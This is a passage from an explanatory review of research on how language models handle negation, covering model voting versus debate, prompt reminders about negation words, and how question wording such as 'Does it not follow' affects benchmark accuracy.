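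When Kim and colleagues took a majority vote among GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the failure rate was 46%, no better than the average for the three models alone. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, voting should have removed many of them. When the models debated the question before a final judgement, the rate fell to 25%. This suggests that the models share a tendency to repeat the original answer, but can often correct this when prompted to reconsider.

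None of these comparisons includes a model as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. They show that reasoning reduces the failure, but not how much of it remains in current reasoning models.

### Reminding a model about the "not"

If models overlook negation, a reminder should help. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) tested this on about 90,000 sentences from the benchmark by García-Ferrero and colleagues. The models had to judge each sentence true or false. Some prompts also warned them to watch for negation, and others told them they were experts on it. The researchers compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, so the models couldn't reason before answering.

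The largest gain in overall accuracy was 3.17 percentage points, from 57.8% to 60.9%, and the largest gain on items with "distractors" was 25.14 points, from 7.2% to 32.4%. Both came from IBM's Granite 3.0, a small model with 2 billion parameters, but with differently worded warnings. The largest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5 14B, gained at most 1.7 points overall, and three of the four prompts made it slightly worse.

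The 25-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would score 50%. Distractor items also don't necessarily test understanding of "not". The paper's example, "A use may be a document in certain contexts", contains no negation word and is false because of an out-of-place word. A model might do better on such items by answering "False" more often. GPT-2 Large, which was at chance overall, got 86% of the distractor items right without being given any warning.

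Barreto and Jana also measured the models' attention to negation words. Listing words such as "not" and "never" in the prompt raised this measure by a third in Qwen2.5 14B, but the model's overall accuracy fell from 66.9% to 66.3%. Too little attention to negation words therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least for that model. This fits the evidence from inside models that they represent the negation but that it has too little effect on their output.

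### Changing the question

Changing the question itself can have a much larger effect than a reminder. For the 29 models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, which answered without reasoning where possible, the effect of adding "not" depended on where it went:

| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is it probable that Savir will be at the party? | 71.4% |
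| Is it *not* probable that Savir will be at the party? | 56.5% |
| Does it follow that Savir will probably be at the party? | 67.7% |
| Does it *not* follow that Savir will probably be at the party? | 29.2% |

The strongest models had the largest drops on the last form, "Does it not follow". Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on it than on the other negated forms.

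The likely reason is that "Does it not follow…?", like "Is it not correct…?", sounds like a request for agreement. A strong model may do badly because it has learned how people use the phrase. This is good evidence that tests can exaggerate the failure, and neither retraining nor reasoning is needed to explain it.

But the models also did worse with "Is it false that" than with "Is it true that", and "Is it false that" is hard to mistake for an invitation to agree. Some items in the answer key are debatable, but the result still suggests that negation makes the task harder for these models even when the question is clear.
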